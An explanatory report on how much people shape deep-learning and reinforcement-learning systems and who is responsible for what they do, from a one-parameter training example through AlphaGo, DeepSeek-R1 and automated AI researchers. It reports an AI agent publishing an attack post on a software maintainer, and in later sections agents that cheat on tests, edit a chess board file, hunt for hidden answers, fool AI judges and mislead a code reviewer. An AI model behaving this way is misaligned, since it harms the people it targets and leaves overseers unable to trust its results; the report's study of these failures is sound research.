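# Human intervention in deep learning and reinforcement learning, and responsibility for what AI systems do

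## What human intervention, learning and responsibility mean here

Deep learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of building software without writing out its rules. In deep learning, a computer adjusts the numbers in a neural network, a large layered function, until its outputs fit a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the computer adjusts a system's behaviour according to the score its actions earn. Developers often combine the two. Human intervention is any choice by a person that shapes what such a system does, from picking the examples to switching the machine off. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers all ask how much human intervention remains and who is responsible for the results, but they do not always mean the same thing by these terms.

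In February 2026, a blog post attacking a software maintainer raised the question of who was responsible for it. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He turned down a small speed improvement from an account named crabby-rathbun, which then posted a link to the blog post attacking him, as Willison (2026) recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An AI agent seems to have run the account. Such an agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as writing code and publishing web pages. The person who had set it up later came forward anonymously, in a statement Shambaugh reproduced in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied having ordered the attack or having read it before it was published.

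### How a network learns

A network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs other numbers. The numbers stored inside it, called parameters or weights, determine which output each input produces. Training changes the parameters. The smallest possible example has a single parameter, w, and predicts by multiplying the input x by w.

Suppose that x is 2, the right answer (the target) is 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 1 × 2 = 2, which is 4 too low. A loss function turns this error into a single number for training to reduce. Squared error is a common choice, and here it gives (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For squared error it is 2 × (wx − target) × x, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. The learning rate, here 0.05, controls how far w moves. The new w is the old one minus the learning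 rate times the gradient, which gives 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises from 2 to 3.6, and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76.

Every further step removes 40% of the remaining error. The next prediction is 4.56, and after ten steps in all the prediction is within 0.03 of the target, with w very near 3. Nobody entered the 3 directly, but a person chose the multiplication, the example, the target, the squared error and the learning rate, and those choices determine whether w settles and where. At a learning rate of 0.3, the same procedure overshoots the target by more at each step.

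A deep network goes through the same step with up to billions of parameters at once, in layers that feed one another. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) uses the spam filter as its example of learning from labelled data. People mark emails as spam or not spam, training finds patterns in them, and the filter then sorts unmarked mail. In an older kind of filter, a programmer might have written a rule against the word "lottery", which anyone could have found and deleted. A learned filter may treat the word the same way without containing any such rule. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, draws the same contrast and adds that even the people who build modern systems have difficulty explaining why a system produced a given output.

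In reinforcement learning, the system learns from rewards instead of marked answers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle that starts when the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as the positions of a robot arm and a cup. The agent then chooses an action, such as closing the gripper, using its policy, the rule that links situations to actions. The surroundings change, and the agent receives the new state and a reward, a single number for how well it is doing. A learning algorithm uses that record to adjust the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as the largest expected total reward over the whole task, so an action that brings no reward now can still be worth taking if it leads to reward later. A person still has to decide what the arm is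 rewarded for, even though no one has to show it the right grip.

### Design, direction and supervision

People can intervene at three stages. Design means choosing the data, the loss or reward, and the tests before release. Direction means giving a finished system instructions and permissions for a task. Supervision means watching the system run, and approving what it does or stopping it.

A spam filter can have a lot of any one of these and almost none of the others. One office has a filter with a great deal of design and little else. The firm that made it paid people to label millions of emails and tested the result for months, but the office staff changed no settings and have never opened the junk folder. A second office has a crude filter, trained in an afternoon on a few old messages. Its manager gave it detailed orders to let forty clients through, hold anything with an invoice attached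 and delete nothing, but nobody has looked at it since. A third office has the same crude filter and no orders, but a clerk reads through the junk folder every evening and moves out any messages that don't belong there.

If a job application went missing at each of the three offices, the useful evidence would be in the labelling and testing at the first, the manager's orders at the second, and what the clerk did that evening at the third. Asking how much human control there was would not help much, because each office had some.

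In the crabby-rathbun case, the human intervention was mostly direction. The companies that trained the underlying models had done the design, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company had a full view of what the agent was doing. The operator gave the agent broad standing instructions to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and keep a blog. A plain-English file, the "soul" document, gave the agent a personality, with instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, and not to be an asshole. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", which gave it broad permission to reply without asking. By the operator's own account, supervision consisted of replies of five to ten words. The agent kept running for six days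 after the attack appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human posing as one. To support the first possibility, he cited 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written by hand. But the operator is anonymous, has every reason to play down their own part, and produced no activity logs. Shambaugh was the victim, and these are his personal estimates, argued carefully but from limited records.

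Even the 75% leaves open who wrote the soul document, which Shambaugh could not establish. Some lines have spelling mistakes that look human. Others read like machine text, and the default version of the file, which comes with the OpenClaw software that ran the agent, includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack resulted from bad instructions. If the agent added them, it resulted from a decision to let an agent rewrite its own instructions with almost no supervision. Either way, nobody supervised the post, but human choices contributed to it.

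### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Shambaugh's refusal of the code was one of the causes of the post, since without it there would have been nothing to retaliate against, yet no sensible person would blame him. Being among the causes of an event is called causal responsibility, and by itself it shows little about whether someone is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If that person had no reason to expect an explosion, they still caused it, but it is doubtful that they are to blame.

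Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for it, which are each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had enough control over what they did and known enough about it.

Knowledge is the harder one to define. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Most philosophers think he loses that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he threw away the manual or ignored a warning sign above the button. Some go further and argue that he is to blame for throwing away the manual only if he knew at that moment what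 he was risking. If he didn't know, they have to ask whether an earlier act made him to blame for that ignorance, then perhaps one before that, which could excuse a great many people. Others reply that it can be enough for a person to have the knowledge without thinking about it. On this view, someone who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food is still to blame.

Philosophers also disagree about how exact the foresight has to be. Some require John to have believed that this kind of injury might follow, while others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt. The difference matters for learned systems because their particular outputs are hard to predict. An operator who gives an agent a blog and tells it not to ask before replying may never have imagined an attack on a named programmer. That could count as an excuse for the harm on the stricter view, but not on the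 looser one if the operator believed that the agent might well injure someone's reputation sooner or later.

Automated decisions also raise a problem for the control condition. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze considers loan decisions that a computer makes without anyone's approval and that nobody could exactly predict. Both control and knowledge appear to be missing, which seems to leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

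Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it does not always require both control and knowledge. English law can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong that the employer neither committed nor could have prevented. It can also make the producer of a defective product pay without proof that the producer knew, or should have known, about the defect.

### What lawyers mean by autonomy

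The Law Commission's paper defines autonomy as an AI system's ability to "complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight". In this report's terms, the definition describes a system with little direction and little supervision, but does not cover human design. The paper defines adaptiveness as the ability to "learn and evolve and thereby change its outputs over time". It illustrates both with AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go. AlphaGo chose its own moves, and expert observers thought one of them was a blunder until it turned out to be a good move, using a strategy nobody had taught the program.

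European Union law ties adaptiveness to a narrower period. Article 3 of the Artificial Intelligence Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble that explains its terms, describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement, together with "capabilities to operate without human intervention". It describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, as the European Commission points out in its non-binding guidelines. A spam filter whose weights never change after release can therefore still be an AI system under the Act.

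The threshold for autonomy is low. In the Commission's reading, a program that produces nothing until a person types something in still has some independence, as long as no person specifies the exact output. Human intervention can also be indirect, through automated controls that let people delegate a task or supervise it. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail to meet the threshold. However, running unattended is not enough to make something AI. A garden sprinkler on a timer can run without human intervention, but it carries out a rule that somebody wrote, and Recital 12 excludes programs of that sort.

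The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, used "autonomy" in another sense in its July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Tom Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on the statement, autonomy there means an unpredictable relation between input and output, reasoning that people cannot inspect, and a user's limited ability to control the result. This sense is closer to the knowledge condition than to the amount of supervision. The Law Commission describes a diagnostic tool whose every result a medical professional reviews before the patient receives it, and a customer-service chatbot that runs with almost no oversight. The tool could be just as unpredictable as the chatbot, despite being supervised much more closely.

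None of these definitions makes the machine responsible for what it does. *What is AI?*, which explains the definition of AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up for its member countries, describes autonomy as the result of people delegating a task. It also states that a system's objectives always trace back to a human who began its development.

AI systems have no legal personality today, so they cannot hold rights or owe duties as people and companies can. Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so anyone seeking a remedy has to find a person who is liable, and the Law Commission accepts that in some cases there may be no such person. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce took the same view of personality under English law. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs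 because the employee is a person who can commit them. Without legal personality, an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong, so by Whittaker's account no one can be vicariously liable for what the AI itself did, although an employer can be liable for an employee who misused it.

The Law Commission raises the possibility of granting AI systems some form of legal personality, which it calls potentially radical, but it doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. It also lists many people who might be liable, including whoever prepared the training data, the developer of the model, the firm that built the model into a product, the seller and the end user. For crabby-rathbun, the obvious candidates are an anonymous operator and several companies whose models ran the account at different times.

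## What people supply in training, and how that share has shrunk

Several of the people the Law Commission lists as those who might be liable, such as whoever prepared the training data, finish their work before anyone uses the system. Their contribution has changed a great deal in ten years. AlphaGo learned Go from millions of moves by human players. In 2026, AI agents invented training methods for other AI systems and ran the experiments themselves, while people picked the problems and most of the tests.

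### The decisions behind one model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much people decide even when they try to supply very little. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this language model, a network that reads and writes text, to solve problems without showing it how a person would solve them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports most of the training settings.

DeepSeek's engineers first chose the data for a base model, which learned to continue text from 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of web pages and e-books. They also set its architecture, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for any one token. For the next stage, reinforcement learning, the team picked tens of thousands of questions with known answers and wrote the objective. The model earned equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required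 markers. The team set the learning rate, had the model try each question 16 times, and stopped after 10,400 steps. It then chose the tests, including AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and decided to make the model public.

Choosing the training data gave DeepSeek only partial control over what was in it. The team did not set out to train on the output of other companies' AI, but it noticed that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them. Nobody could have read all the data to check. The Law Commission estimates that a person reading day and night would need thousands of years to get through the datasets behind leading language models.

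### The rule that nobody chose

None of these decisions determines what rule the network learns. In the example with one parameter, anyone could look inside the trained network, find a number very near 3, and see that the rule is to multiply by three. A network with 671 billion parameters also contains its whole rule, and anyone with a copy can print the numbers, but reading them would not reveal what the network will do with a new question.

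Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside networks, can recover pieces of the rule. Research in 2024 found that a language model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single "direction", a fixed pattern across the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that put this finding to use. They edited the refusal direction, alongside ordinary training, to help a small model resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. But someone who knows which pattern produces a refusal still does not know which requests will trigger it.

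R1-Zero also writes out its reasoning before it answers, but that text is another output, not a direct view of the rule. Partway through training, "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model rechecked its work, which nobody had taught it to do. Developers can also shape this text, as they can any other output. R1, the product DeepSeek built from R1-Zero, uses "I" more often because the company chose first-person training examples, expecting users to like them. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and may lead users to trust it more than they should.

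### From human games to none

AlphaGo and its successor remain the clearest comparison of training with and without human examples. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, used two neural networks. One first learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server, then improved by playing against itself. The other learned to predict who would win the self-play games. A search program used both networks to look ahead.

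*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. It began with only random parameters and the rules of Go. Its single network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. After the game, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search results and its estimates closer to the actual winner, which makes the next search stronger.

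After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 100 games to 0. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn near the start. Its learning therefore differed from people's in more than speed, and the human games seem to have held its predecessor back.

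Another experiment in the same paper measured the value of two design improvements made by people. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and changed only the architecture. A newer type of layer added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 600-point lead means winning about 97 games in 100. Merging the two networks into one added roughly 600 more.

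### Problems with checkable answers

Unlike Go, most problems outside games lack complete rules and an undisputed winner, so DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions whose answers a program could check. The published list of reasoning data includes 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because it had difficulty determining whether they were correct. The model received 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explained when the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

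During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek brought people back. Human annotators rewrote samples of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. After the first round of this, the score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6% to 71.7%, but the AIME score fell to 59.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of examples, and later training raised the AIME score to 79.8%.

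R1-Zero still depended on human reasoning, because its base model had learned from a great deal of mathematics and code on the web, much of it with the working shown. According to Guo and colleagues, this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the good ones. The 15.6% it scored before any reinforcement learning came from that earlier training.

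### A model that sets its own problems

People still chose the questions for R1-Zero. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that human contribution too. The Absolute Zero Reasoner is a single model that writes small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. Each puzzle is built around a program, an input and the resulting output. The model is given part of this and has to produce the rest, for example by finding an input that would lead to a given output. The system checks the model's work by running each proposed program in Python to find the true answer. It throws out programs that crash, call certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

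A model that writes its own puzzles could make them all trivial, so writing puzzles has a separate reward. The reward is 0 if the model solves the puzzle on every attempt or on none, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. If the model makes eight attempts at each puzzle, a puzzle it solves four times gets a reward of 0.5, and one it solves once gets 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward to puzzles that the model rarely solves.

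People supplied one example, a program that returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues think the model could have started without it. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model in Alibaba's Qwen family from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model, which had learned from 57,000 curated problems, scored 1.8 points lower.

Zhao and colleagues envision this kind of learning continuing "entirely without human intervention". That is a fair description of the loop once it is running, but people chose the types of puzzle, the checks, the reward formulas and the pretrained model. The choice of model mattered a lot. When the team ran the procedure on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, the average rose only from 16.0 to 19.2. The Llama version also occasionally produced reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues, who called it an "uh-oh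 moment" and asked for more work on safety. The reward covered only the puzzles and the format of the answers, so it would not have discouraged such reasoning.

### A learning rule that a machine found

The systems described so far all learned by update rules that people had written as equations. In the one-parameter example, a person chose squared error as the loss. A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) described in *Nature* a system called DiscoRL that automates this choice as well. A second network, called the meta-network, supplies the loss function from which an agent learns.

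The meta-network starts out random, so its guidance is useless at first. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own game or simulated world. The system measures their performance and adjusts the meta-network to help agents learn better. After many rounds, the researchers can use the resulting rule to train new agents. A rule discovered on a standard set of Atari games also worked in two other collections of environments that were not used to discover it. The rules improved as the team added more varied environments.

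Agents trained with DiscoRL make some predictions whose meaning no person defines in advance. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions carried information about coming events, such as large rewards or how uncertain the agent's choices would soon become. An engineer can therefore know what some of the numbers track, but this is much less than having an equation to check by hand. People still picked the environments, wrote the procedure that improves the meta-network, and used reward in the games to judge how good a rule was.

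### AI systems that do the research

The agents that edited the refusal direction were part of a larger experiment in which Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods. The researchers chose ten common failures of language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving way to a user who is wrong). Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to reduce these failures, one at a time, in small open models. Four agents surveyed the published research. Five others each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and wrote the code. Each method was allowed about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program scored the results, the agents shared their findings, and the cycle repeated for up to 48 hours.

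The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes. If a model passes 60% of a test before training and 80% after it, the method has closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closes half of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they hid one test from the agents. On that test, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model.

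For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The conditions favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which must have been lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat it as a direct comparison. The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

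Surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. Human ideas seem to have reached them anyway, through the human research that all of them read first. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a single trial run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, which fits this explanation, though one run is weak evidence.

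The agents also needed rules, which barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or training on the tests. A monitor checked their code before it ran, but a later check still found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from the cheating attempts.

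In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training, the stage meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The seven-point gap probably understates the difference between the two versions, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on that audit, while Anthropic's full training had to cover far more than ten failures.

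### What disappeared and what moved

The table puts these systems side by side.

| System | Human examples used | Who set the task | Who defined success | Who chose to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | 30 million positions from an online Go server | DeepMind | The rules of Go | DeepMind, which entered it in public matches |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | DeepMind | The rules of Go | DeepMind, which published the method and results |
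| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | No worked solutions in the last stage, but a base model trained on web pages and e-books | DeepSeek, by choosing the questions | DeepSeek, through reference answers and program tests | DeepSeek, which made the model public |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner (2025) | One trivial program, plus a pretrained base model | The model, within puzzle types that people chose | The researchers, through reward formulas and Python checks | The researchers, who published the method and results |
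| DiscoRL (2025) | None, but environments that people built | The researchers, by choosing the environments | The environments' designers, through rewards | Google DeepMind, which published the code and one learned rule |
| Automated researchers (2026) | Published research, plus pretrained models | The researchers, by choosing ten failures | The researchers, through tests and limits on side effects | The researchers for the code, Anthropic for its Claude models |

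Judging by the column of examples, human input is disappearing. People first stopped supplying moves, then worked solutions, then questions, and in two of the later systems they also stopped writing the learning rule or the training method. Results mostly improved. On this reading, a future system will take over whatever people still do.

The other columns have changed much less. Only the Absolute Zero Reasoner chose its own tasks, within limits that people had set. In every row, people or companies defined success, or adopted a definition that others had written, and decided what to publish. The two systems that used no human examples at all learned from games and simulated worlds whose rules and scoring people had written. For the other systems, "no human data" described only the last stage of training, after the model had learned from an enormous amount of human text.

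The evidence better supports the view that human input has moved from examples to objectives and tests, and that each remaining decision now has more effect. A mistake in AlphaGo Zero's scoring would have affected everything it learned, whereas one bad game among AlphaGo's 30 million training positions would have made no visible difference to its play. The important human choices are therefore easier to find than when they were scattered through millions of examples, although the people who made them may have had no idea what rule the system would learn.

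Models have begun to do some of the testing. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 approved the code written by agents built on the same model, and language models graded many of the answers. People wrote the criteria, but a model judged whether a case met them.

Automated researchers also need a test to improve against, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures often have none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this to cause trouble because much of the work of making AI systems safe consists of loosely defined tasks that are hard to check. They argue that automated research on such tasks could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would still decide whether to release the next system, but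 they could be wrongly confident that it was safe.

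## What a reward signal does and who chooses it

AlphaGo Zero's scoring came from the rules of Go. Most tasks have no agreed rules for winning, so somebody has to decide what counts as doing well and turn it into a number. Training then adjusts the system to raise that number, including in ways that person never considered.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

The quantity that training usually tries to raise is the expected discounted return. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

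G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. An engineer picks the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. "Expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, since chance affects both the agent's actions and its surroundings.

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of learning algorithms, raise the expected return by repeating one update:

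θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

In this line, θ (theta) stands for the policy's parameters and α (alpha) for the learning rate. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the agent's action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. The update therefore makes actions followed by a high return more likely, and a higher return moves the parameters further.

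Suppose a robot arm can either close its gripper or wait, and a parameter θ sets the probability of closing it at 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the probability is 50%. The arm happens to close the gripper, picks up the cup and receives a return of 1. For that action, ∇ log π is 1 minus the probability of closing the gripper, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, θ rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, which raises the probability to 55%. If the arm had crushed the cup and received a return of −1, the probability would have fallen to 45%.

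Rewards normally stop when training ends. When someone asks a released chatbot a question, no program scores the answer and the parameters don't change. Clicking the thumbs-up button doesn't change them immediately either, although the company may use the click in later training. Rewards affect a released system only through the changes they made to its parameters during training, and the resulting habits can outlast the conditions that produced them.

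### The lift that stranded an executive

Some systems keep learning while in use. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined a lift that learns from experience and one day leaves an executive stuck for half an hour. A version of his example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without anything breaking.

Suppose the lift serves 1,000 passengers and training could produce either of two policies. Policy A makes everyone wait 20 seconds, while policy B makes 999 people wait 18 seconds and one person wait 1,800. If the reward subtracts a point for every second of waiting, A loses 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 points and B loses 999 × 18 + 1,800 = 19,782, so training favours B. If the reward subtracts the square of each wait instead, A loses 1,000 × 400 = 400,000 points and B loses 999 × 324 + 3,240,000 = 3,563,676, so training strongly favours A.

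The person who chose to add up the seconds gave the long wait only a small penalty, though nobody asked for that wait. Under that formula, B would score better until the one unlucky passenger had waited 2,018 seconds, nearly 34 minutes. Squaring the waiting times lowers the limit to about 276 seconds, which is still a long wait for a lift. An engineer who thought no one should ever wait that long would have to add a separate penalty for it.

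The discount factor can further reduce the penalty for a long wait. Suppose the lift loses a point for each second of waiting and γ is 0.99 per second. Counting from when the passenger presses the button, the lift loses about 18 points for a 20-second wait and about 100 for a half-hour wait, because everything after the first few minutes counts for very little. The half-hour wait is 90 times as long, but its penalty is only about five and a half times as large. An engineer could easily choose 0.99 to make training more stable, without thinking about stranded passengers.

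### Where rewards come from

When engineers write a reward formula by hand, as with the lift, they decide what to measure and how much each measurement counts. This works best when the aim is easy to measure, as with waiting times or the profits of a price-setting agent. It usually fails because the formula leaves something out. The lift's formula measured total waiting time but not fairness between passengers, so an unfair policy incurred no extra penalty. Anyone who obtains the formula afterwards can read it and find what is missing, though.

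Nobody has a formula for a tactful letter, but most people can choose between two letters. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, record their choices, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 73%. If 90% of the labellers actually chose A, training would widen the difference toward 2.2, where the formula gives 90%. The scores then become the rewards for training the language model itself.

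The labellers judge the answers, but the company hires them, writes their instructions and picks the answers they compare. Training can also erase their disagreements. If they split 60 to 40 between two styles, the reward model's scores for the two end up about 0.4 apart. A language model trained hard on those scores will still use the more popular style nearly every time, because that style always scores higher. Labellers also reward only what they notice, so they can prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, or flattery to criticism. The reward model makes mistakes of its own by overrating some answers, and reinforcement learning tends to find those answers.

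Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers also use language models as judges. People choose the standard by writing principles or a rubric (a scoring guide), and the judge model applies it to far more answers than people could read. They do not see most of its judgements, and a rubric that asks for honesty about uncertainty might lead it to give full marks to any answer containing "I may be wrong". Models can also learn in training to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models learned to cheat too subtly for an AI judge to notice, or to fool the judge by impersonating it.

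An automatic checker, like those used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is an ordinary program that compares an answer with a stored solution or runs code against tests. Flattery has no effect on it, and it can check millions of answers cheaply. But its results depend on the tests, and the people who write them cannot think of every case. If an engineer asks for a program that sorts any list but tests it on only three, a program that stores and prints those three sorted lists will pass. Programmers usually write tests to catch honest mistakes, and such tests may miss the shortcuts found by an algorithm that tries thousands of approaches and keeps whatever passes.

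Commercial developers combine these sources, so someone has to decide how much each reward counts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, lists both human preference data and reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written while missing what the people who designed it wanted. Researchers also use the term when a released model exploits a test or a badly worded task, even though the model no longer receives a reward.

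Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, so the post may leave things out, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to want this finding exaggerated.

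The habit can persist where cheating no longer works. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested coding models on hard, unfamiliar problems in an environment secured against leaks. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some tried to recover deleted files or searched the computer for a newer copy of the code. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak answers. That fits how reward works, but they did not observe the training. Their software also could not test OpenAI's GPT models.

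Measured rates of hacking range from zero to nearly nine runs in ten, depending on the test as well as the model. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game but hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs. The models had no realistic way to win fairly, so these results show what they did when stuck and are only weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary work.

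On the more varied tasks of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero's narrow reward may have contributed, but one model is not enough evidence to establish that.

The newest figures on cheating cover 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives other results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These three Google models therefore ranged from 8% to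 almost 63%. Reinforcement learning does not produce a fixed amount of cheating, and a developer's choices probably make a large difference, though these results do not show which ones.

METR and Gray Swan used different tests, so their results don't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem between June and November. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations go wrong, warns against pooling such rates, because "reward hacking" covers several different things, from fooling a reward model to tampering with the computer that runs the test. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking, and plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent has used one.

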